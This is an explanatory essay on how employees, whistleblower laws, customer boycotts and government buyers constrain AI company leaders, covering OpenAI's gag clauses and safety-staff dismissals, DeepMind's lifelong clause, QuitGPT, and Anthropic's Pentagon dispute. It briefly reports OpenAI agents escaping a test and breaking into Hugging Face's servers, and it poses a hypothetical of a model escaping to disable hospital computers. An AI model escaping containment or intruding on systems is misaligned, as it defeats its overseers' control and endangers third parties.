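Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The news site Vox reported the terms in May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published documents Altman had signed in 2023 that gave OpenAI wide power to take back former employees' equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI removed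 the gag clause from its exit papers, said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and released former employees from the clause unless it also bound OpenAI.

OpenAI gave up little by conceding. If it had kept the gag clause, every researcher it hoped to hire would have known what to expect on leaving, at a time when its rivals wanted the same people. Its critics had also made a specific demand. Sayidali and colleagues say that the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection" and that the company gave way because of media coverage.

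In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers objected that the confidentiality terms in their contracts were so wide that they could not speak openly about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

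1. Not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
2. To create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To let staff raise risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

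The last promise is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

### DeepMind's lifelong clause

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to reduce the electricity grid's energy use and carbon emissions. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Project Nimbus, Google's contract with the Israeli government. Breese reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting. Liguori then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" because of a policy against "aggressive language".

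A Google DeepMind engineer resigned on 20 October 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she objected to current military contracts rather than to a possible AI catastrophe. Steinhorn reports the engineer's specific concern that the contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill.

Liguori also disclosed a clause in her contract that forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. She told Steinhorn that she had found nothing as restrictive at any other frontier developer. She had been prepared for Google to fire her over her activism, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Another DeepMind researcher resigned in October over military work. The two resignations led colleagues in Britain to check their contracts for the clause, according to International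 Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

Google changed its position in stages. By early November it had dropped the restriction for new employees and said it did not enforce it against former employees. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that existing staff still wanted it removed from their contracts. On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that Google was looking to amend those contracts too, and credited Liguori's campaign.

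Staff had a good reason to want more than an assurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a former employee sees a 5% chance that Google would sue her over an interview, and that a lawsuit would cost her $1 million. The interview then has an expected cost of $50,000 and no personal benefit. If an executive's promise reduces the chance to 1%, the expected cost is still $10,000, and a later executive could withdraw the promise. A clause can therefore keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an internal discussion of the clause that dozens of employees joined. One employee argued that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people."

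A Google spokesperson replied that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. That is hard to reconcile with a lifelong ban on criticism, whether or not Google meant to enforce it. Google could drop the ban and lose very little, as OpenAI could in 2024. It has not given up the military contracts that made Liguori resign.

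### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws differ most in how serious a danger must be for reporting it to be protected, and in whether the danger must involve a breach of the law. The table compares three laws in force with the main US proposal. It includes Britain's law because DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
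|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can investigate | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees if the employee wins |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019), which the EU's AI Act extends to breaches of that act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including conduct that defeats the law's purpose | The employer or an authority, or the public in some cases | Interim relief and full compensation, under each country's rules |
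| Britain's Employment Rights Act (1996) | Employees and many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to anyone's health or safety, among other wrongs | The employer or a regulator, or the press under strict conditions | Compensation with no upper limit for an unfair dismissal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees of AI companies | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | The employer, federal regulators or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

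Suppose an engineer runs security tests at a frontier developer. She believes a new model could break out of its test environment and shut down the computers of several hospitals, which might kill a dozen patients and cause $300 million of damage. No law forbids the test, and her managers have heard her objection but intend to go ahead with it.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess safety risks from frontier AI models. But it counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. If such an employee warned the attorney general about a smaller risk and the company dismissed her for it, SB 53 would probably not help her. She would have a much better case if she had reported that the company broke its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to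 follow their frameworks and protects covered employees who report violations. A colleague who trained a model but had no responsibility for its risks could not use the new protections. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group it covers and weakened its safeguards.

If she worked in an EU country, she would have to connect the danger to a breach of EU law. The AI Act makes this easier because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A test that is lawful in California might therefore breach European law. She could also go to the press if she had good reason to think the danger to the public was imminent or obvious.

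British law would fit her case best. It protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule and only one life is at risk. It also voids any contract term that would stop such a disclosure, including DeepMind's clause. But it protects disclosures of information rather than opinion, so it would do little for a former employee who says only that Google should not sell AI to armies.

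The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect the engineer if she went to a federal regulator, since a dozen deaths in hospitals would be a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would not protect her if she went to a reporter. Sayidali and colleagues think the Act is the strongest of the US proposals. They point out that federal employees have been protected under the same standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

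Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act contains its own version of the protections. Congress had passed none of these by late August 2026, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Until a federal law passes, most American AI employees depend on state laws, and most states protect only people who report illegal conduct. New York's general whistleblower law also protects people who report dangers to public health or safety.

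Anthropic's staff gained another way to report wrongdoing when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee who believed that the company had deceived investors about a model's dangers could take the evidence to the financial regulator. She would have to show that she reasonably suspected fraud, so the law would not help an employee who thought a plan was reckless but that Anthropic had described it accurately.

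### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang managed safety programmes. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident disclosed in July, in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

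OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

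The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. They answered rumours as well as reasons that they said OpenAI had given them.

| Claim | The researchers' reply |
|---|---|
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. |
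| Wang read an executive's email | The executive had given her access for recruiting. She asked for its removal, but the IT department failed to act. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
| Balesni shared sensitive material with outsiders | He was working with other companies on joint safety commitments, with the knowledge of directors and senior executives. He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details first. |
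| They leaked information to The Information for an article about a less monitorable model design | They did not, and do not know who did. The article undermined their own work. |
| They were involved in sharing a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe that it rests on a mistake. |

In the letter, the three also recommended that OpenAI keep the promise Altman made publicly on 12 September to place outside safety auditors within the company. They said it should not adopt designs that make its models harder to monitor. Researchers can currently learn something about a model's intentions by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but the three warned that this was becoming less reliable. They also recommended that OpenAI support open discussion with outside safety organisations and set out clearly how staff may work with them.

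OpenAI said the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not say what each person had done. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

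The two accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say some were still changing when they acted. Dated policies, emails and access logs could probably settle much of this. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish them, such as protecting its former employees' privacy or avoiding a lawsuit. But because it stayed silent, the remaining staff had to guess what was now forbidden. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. An employee who hears this without knowing which rule Korbak broke may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether, even if OpenAI wants those conversations to continue.

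### Can an employer blame a breach of confidentiality?

Whistleblower laws cover cases in which the employer gives another reason for a dismissal. Under SB 53, an employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The EU directive helps employees more, because once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation.

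Korbak, Wang and Balesni could struggle to shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. METR is a private organisation and is not on SB 53's list of permitted recipients for reports, so Korbak's conversations with it would not count as protected disclosures, nor would Balesni's exchanges with other companies. The three employees' warnings to managers or directors might count, but only if those warnings described a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The employees would then have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissals.

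If they managed that, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence. A court would ask whether the rule existed when they acted, whether they broke it, and whether other people who did the same had kept their jobs. OpenAI would struggle to prove its case if it were still writing its rules. Wang's case might depend on whether she reported the email as quickly as she says.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI raised the same problem of proof. In January 2026, the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues observe, hardly anyone can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. That uncertainty protects leaders who retaliate and leaves honest employers under suspicion.

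### The case for secrecy

Companies that handle dangerous technology do need to keep some secrets. If someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they could run it without the developer's safeguards. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal repeat the attack. Safety warnings can also encourage the behavior they warn about. Korbak and colleagues were trying to get companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor, but an article about one company's supposed progress on such a design could encourage rivals to copy it.

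Secrecy also makes some outside oversight possible. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave it access to internal information. Companies will probably show auditors and safety staff less if they expect them to pass on what they learn. Employees can also be wrong, because someone alarmed by one test may not know about the safeguards that another team has added.

These are good reasons to protect technical details and to send warnings first to people who can keep them confidential. They do not justify a non-disparagement clause, because a company can forbid a researcher to reveal a model's design without forbidding her to call its leaders reckless. The "Right to Warn" letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, and OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism in 2024 but kept its confidentiality rules.

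Other secretive fields have ways for insiders to report problems. Since 1978, US law has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems to the regulator, and intelligence officers can take classified complaints to an inspector general or to congressional committees. These systems depend on officials who can keep a secret and understand the complaint. A state attorney general's office may not be able to judge whether a model is hiding its reasoning, so an AI employee might reasonably doubt that a confidential report would achieve anything and go to the press instead.

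Vague secrecy rules also let leaders dismiss a critic for a breach they would overlook in an ally. Written rules on working with outside organisations, which Korbak and colleagues recommended, would make this harder. They would also let an honest company show a court exactly which rule an employee had broken.

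## Boycotts, cancellations and large private buyers

When employees reveal how a company behaves, its customers can respond by taking their money elsewhere. Customers need nobody's permission to do this and, unlike employees, do not risk their jobs. Their leverage depends on how much they pay, how easily they can switch and whether they leave together.

### What customers can withhold

Individual subscribers can withhold their monthly fee, which is $20 for the vast majority of paying US households, according to PNC Bank data reported in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. They can sign up with a rival in minutes, but inertia may be a bigger obstacle than switching. *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), a study of subscription services in general, estimates that inattention and the trouble of cancelling roughly double sellers' revenues on average.

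According to *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and about 20% of Anthropic's at the start of 2026. OpenAI's share has since fallen, and in August its finance chief told shareholders that business customers now supplied most of its revenue (IT之家, *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务*, 2026). Subscribers are the hardest customers to organise, because there are millions of them and they don't know each other.

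*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) estimates that about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays. When free users leave, OpenAI loses some advertising revenue but saves the cost of answering their questions. Their departure probably worries its leaders less than it used to. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in December 2026 that revenue had replaced the number of users as the company's main measure.

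Businesses that buy model access for their staff or their own software can withhold much larger sums than individual subscribers can. Switching takes them more work, because they may have to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and put a new supplier through a security review. A business that already uses two suppliers can more credibly threaten to leave one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more firms were using several models, but that most still concentrated their use on one. Businesses are fewer than subscribers and easier to bring together, but many compete with each other, and US competition law can forbid competitors to agree on a joint boycott.

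Some companies resell a model or build it into their own products. Apple has offered ChatGPT through Siri since 2024 and plans features that use Google's Gemini, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Hits 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Subscribers Top 50 Million* (2026). Such a company can move millions of users by switching to a competitor's model, without having to persuade them. In 2025, press reports attributed around a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

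But these companies often need the developer too. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, another coding tool, short notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf at the time, and Windsurf had to find other ways to offer Claude.

### How large would a boycott have to be?

*Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to replace Anthropic on a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million. OpenAI would lose $200 million in subscription revenue if 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month left for one month, or if about 830,000 left for a year.

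The table compares those numbers with two measures of OpenAI's size. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months* quotes the company's February figure of more than 50 million consumer subscribers. OpenAI has since announced more than 100 million subscribers, but that total includes business plans. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a more recent measure, OpenAI's total revenue. Businesses supply more than half of that revenue, so consumers must pay less than $25 billion a year, which makes the percentages in the last column minimums.

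| Time away | Subscribers needed | Share of consumer subscribers, February 2026 | Share of consumer revenue, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 million | 20% | 9.6% |
| 3 months | 3.3 million | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 6 months | 1.7 million | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 830,000 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The revenue lost in a year-long boycott by fewer than one in fifty subscribers would therefore have equaled the contract's maximum value. This assumes that subscription revenue is as profitable as Pentagon revenue, and that everyone who left would otherwise have paid for the whole year.

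IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), which covers the study by Egan and colleagues, reports that 77% of OpenAI's new subscribers still pay after one month and about 45% after a year. Even without a boycott, a typical new subscriber would have paid for only seven or eight of the next twelve months, so the boycott would need about 1.3 million of them.

The contract may also be worth more to OpenAI than its price. If OpenAI's leaders expected it to lead to $2 billion of government business, 8.3 million subscribers, or 17% of the February total, would have to cancel for a year to offset that revenue. The leaders would also gain little by conceding if the boycotters, like researchers who have already resigned, would not come back.

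OpenAI loses and replaces far more than 2% of its subscribers in an ordinary year, so its leaders would need some other way to know that people were leaving over the contract. This is why boycotters also write reviews, sign petitions and talk to reporters.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Users protested on social media and in petitions. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others had become attached to its warm tone. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers.

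The users had made a specific request, which OpenAI could easily meet because it still had the model. No published count shows how many people cancelled. Altman probably responded to the volume of complaints and the risk of cancellations rather than to a measured loss.

The concession lasted about six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests from users, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With so few people using the model, OpenAI had less to lose by then, and it had given users notice.

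Customers, like employees, can push a leader towards more risk. The 2025 protest to bring back GPT-4o, for example, did not make ChatGPT safer. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because it flattered users too much, and had designed GPT-5 to flatter them less. The protesters were partly asking for a trait that the company considered a flaw.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

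A loose coalition of activists and digital organisers started the QuitGPT campaign in early 2026. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, they objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders, including Brockman's gift to a group supporting President Trump, and to the government's use of OpenAI's models. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI announced the Pentagon deal on 27 February.

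The campaign's totals include people who did much less than cancel a subscription. At the start of March, it claimed that 1.5 million people had "taken action" (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*). The later figure of 2.5 million in FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* includes people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers said that 4.5 million people had joined and estimated that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. That would be 0.4% of OpenAI's consumer subscribers in February.

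App data show a sharp reaction but a small loss of users. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the previous day. Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% that day and 5% on Sunday, but ended up only 2% below the previous week's level. Part of the fall was probably because fewer people work or study at the weekend.

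Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, as news spread that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so even if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

Many of Claude's new users may have kept ChatGPT as well. A study of seven AI assistants up to December 2025, summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, found that major launches tended to enlarge the whole market and found little evidence that the leading assistants took users from one another.

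Subscription records also suggest that subscribers did not leave in large numbers. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude still paid for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the rest. Overall, about a fifth of the group had stopped paying, whatever their reason, although the data may miss some cancellations. Without figures for an earlier period, nobody can tell how many left because of the boycott.

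Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the contract, and the company added an explicit bar on domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott's organisers credit public pressure for the change. Customers probably made the problem more urgent, but employees, researchers and the press were objecting at the same time. OpenAI kept the contract, so it conceded much less than the boycotters wanted.

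The lost revenue alone does not explain even that concession. If 200,000 people each cancelled a $240-a-year subscription, OpenAI lost $48 million a year, less than a quarter of the contract's maximum value. Altman may have feared that many more would cancel, or that the anger would make it harder to recruit researchers.

The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so this can only be an estimate based on lost revenue. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), investors valued the company at $730 billion on the day of the Pentagon deal. By November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

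QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as a youth-led movement. Brockman later called the first half of the year quite difficult for OpenAI. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) links that difficulty to Anthropic's lead among business customers and does not mention a boycott.

### How often boycotts work

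In one of the first systematic counts, *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (1985), the psychologist Monroe Friedman identified 90 boycotts from press reports and other records. He judged that 24 of them, about 27%, had at least partly achieved their stated aims.

The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005, all of them against US companies. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he compared companies that conceded with those that did not. A boycott was more likely to succeed if it attracted a lot of media coverage and if the company's reputation was already declining. King has said in interviews that roughly a quarter of the companies he studied conceded something, and that press attention predicted success better than the number of people who signed a petition.

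These rates are probably too high for boycotts in general, because both studies omit campaigns that nobody reported, most of which presumably failed. Some companies may also have changed their conduct for other reasons during a boycott. Still, King's results help explain how a campaign could have influenced OpenAI even though it led few subscribers to cancel. Altman had to consider how the coverage might affect recruitment, business sales and relations with politicians.

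QuitGPT met some of these conditions better than others. It attracted a lot of coverage and asked people to do something easy. Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign against technology companies, reports the QuitGPT team's view that the most effective boycotts in history were "narrow and easy". QuitGPT targeted only one product, but its complaints ranged from political donations to immigration enforcement and military work. OpenAI could not have satisfied all of the boycott's supporters with one decision, so it had less reason to try to satisfy them.

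### What business buyers ask for

Business customers have won terms that protect their data. In 2023, Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT after some of them had pasted confidential code into it, and several banks restricted its use. That August, OpenAI launched a version for large companies and promised not to train models on their data. Egan and colleagues note that AI companies now generally do not train on business customers' data. When Apple added ChatGPT to Siri, it announced that OpenAI would not store users' requests.

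Conditions that would protect the public from a dangerous model are much rarer. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, came closest to setting one when the two companies created a joint board to review major releases for safety. But in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval.

No private buyer has publicly made its business conditional on a frontier developer delaying a model, accepting outside safety inspections or replacing its chief executive. Some may have done so privately, since these contracts are usually confidential. But buyers have little reason to make such demands. A bank that insists on an extra month of testing waits longer for a better model while its competitors may not, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Buyers have more reason to insist on safety when they would have to pay for an accident, as a hospital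 or an insurer might.

Businesses more often leave because of price. The Information suggests that companies might cancel ChatGPT or Claude because the office software they already buy from Google or Microsoft includes some chatbot features.

### Uber's founder and his investors

At Uber, a customer boycott was connected to the removal of the company's leader but did not cause it. In January 2017, taxi drivers in New York stopped serving Kennedy airport to protest against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Uber kept operating there and suspended its higher peak prices. Critics accused it of undermining the strike, and about 200,000 people deleted their accounts.

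Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, also sat on a council of business leaders that advised Trump. He left it within a week. Uber had about 40 million monthly riders, so the deletions amounted to around 0.5% of its riders, close to the share QuitGPT claimed. As at OpenAI, the demand was easy to meet and employees were also making it.

Kalanick lost his job five months later, after a series of scandals. In February, Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber and of managers who had ignored her complaints. An investigation led Uber to dismiss more than 20 people. In June, five large investors demanded in a letter that Kalanick resign. They had about 40% of the votes, too few to remove him over the objections of his allies, who also held super-voting shares. But Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and needed investors' confidence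 to keep raising money. Kalanick resigned as chief executive within hours but stayed on the board.

Customers and staff had damaged Uber's reputation, which gave its investors a reason to act. A similar sequence could threaten the head of an AI company that depends on outside money. OpenAI was still completing a funding round in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Meta can fund much more of its AI work from its advertising profits, so equally angry investors would find it harder to force out Mark Zuckerberg this way.

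### Market Basket's customers and staff

Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, had 71 stores and about 25,000 employees in 2014. Two cousins led rival branches of the family that owned it. In June, directors allied with one of them, Arthur S. Demoulas, dismissed the other, chief executive Arthur T. Demoulas, whom many employees admired for paying them generously and sharing profits.

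In July, employees began large protests, although they had no union. Warehouse staff and drivers stopped most deliveries, so the shelves emptied. Customers shopped at rival supermarkets and taped the receipts to Market Basket's windows. Sales reportedly fell by more than 90%. After about six weeks, with help from the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire, Arthur T. agreed to buy the rival branch's 50.5% of the company for about $1.5 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

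The employees' action left little fresh food to buy, so shoppers did not have to wonder whether enough others would join the boycott. They also had good alternative stores nearby and a specific demand to support. Even with this pressure, Arthur T. needed a controlling owner willing to sell and the money to buy the shares before he could take charge again.

Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, these customers and employees restored a popular leader, but his popularity did not protect him permanently. In September 2025, a board backed by his sisters, who owned a majority of the company, dismissed him again. Some employees and customers protested, but the stores stayed open.

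An AI company's staff could not stop its sales as easily as a shop's staff could, because its finished models would keep working after the researchers walked out. The engineers who run the service could interrupt it, but they might break the law if they sabotaged it instead of just stopping work.

### Would customers reward caution?

A sceptic can argue that customers choose AI by capability and price, and will forgive almost any leader who offers the best model cheaply. Egan and colleagues provide strong evidence for this. Using card payments by 174 million US consumers up to April 2026, they found that switching rose around major model releases. According to IT之家, the increase in people switching or resubscribing to OpenAI or Anthropic was about 25% in the month the company released a stronger model and 23% in the next month.

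The study also estimates that a provider would lose about 4.6% of its paying users if it raised its price by 1%, which is 20 cents on a $20 plan. By that estimate, a 20-cent increase would lose OpenAI more subscribers than a year-long boycott would need to match the value of the Pentagon contract.

OpenAI recovered later in 2026 without giving up the contract that set off the boycott, which fits the sceptic's view. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. The Straits Times attributes the growth to competitive new models, large price cuts and a focus on AI agents.

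But the same evidence suggests that customers who object to a provider lose little by switching. Egan and colleagues found that people had much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI in general, and that they increasingly saw the services as substitutes. If some subscribers will switch to save 20 cents a month, a mild moral objection should also be enough to move them, provided they know about the problem and believe that a rival behaves better.

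Anthropic's gains in early 2026 are consistent with both views. Its share of buyers tripled between January and April. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) places this growth after the release of Claude 4.6, but those months also included the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Although the new model probably explains some of the growth, Claude's downloads jumped on the days when Anthropic's refusal was in the news, so some customers seem to have rewarded the company for setting limits.

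They rewarded it by paying another frontier developer. Like researchers who move to a rival, these customers can punish one leader without slowing the industry. They can also return as soon as OpenAI releases a better model, and they will have less choice if one company pulls far ahead.

Making it easy for customers to switch may even make AI companies less careful. A developer that holds back a model for two more months of tests risks losing customers to a rival that releases one now. Subscribers can see which chatbot works better but seldom know which company has tested more thoroughly. A large buyer could reduce this pressure by promising in its contract to stay with a developer that delays a model for safety tests.

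## Governments as buyers, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government can bargain over an AI model as any large customer can, by attaching conditions to the purchase or buying from someone else. Unlike a bank or other private customer, it can also bar a supplier from a whole class of purchases, forbid its other contractors to use that supplier's products, and change its purchasing rules during a negotiation.

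Officials also lose less from a dispute than private buyers do. A subscriber who cancels gives up a useful product, but when officials drop a good supplier, most of the harm falls on taxpayers and the people who used the product. Officials can therefore hold out for longer. Judges and legislators can stop them, but often only after months.

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used all of these powers against Anthropic. It wanted Dario Amodei to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude.

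### The contract and its two exceptions

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, where it was available through the defence software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

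In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. Talks with Anthropic had begun in late 2025, mostly between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness in December had delayed the talks.

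An argument about a real operation made the talks harder. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood the exchange.

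On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) lists three threats the Pentagon had made: to remove Claude from its systems, to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to drop its safeguards. He points out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

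Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to autonomous weapons only because he considered current AI too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. An AI system could combine millions of these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out mass surveillance.

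On 27 February, President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Hegseth announced on X that the company was a supply-chain risk. Amodei vented about that day's events in an internal post, which someone leaked. He later apologised for its tone.

### OpenAI's agreement

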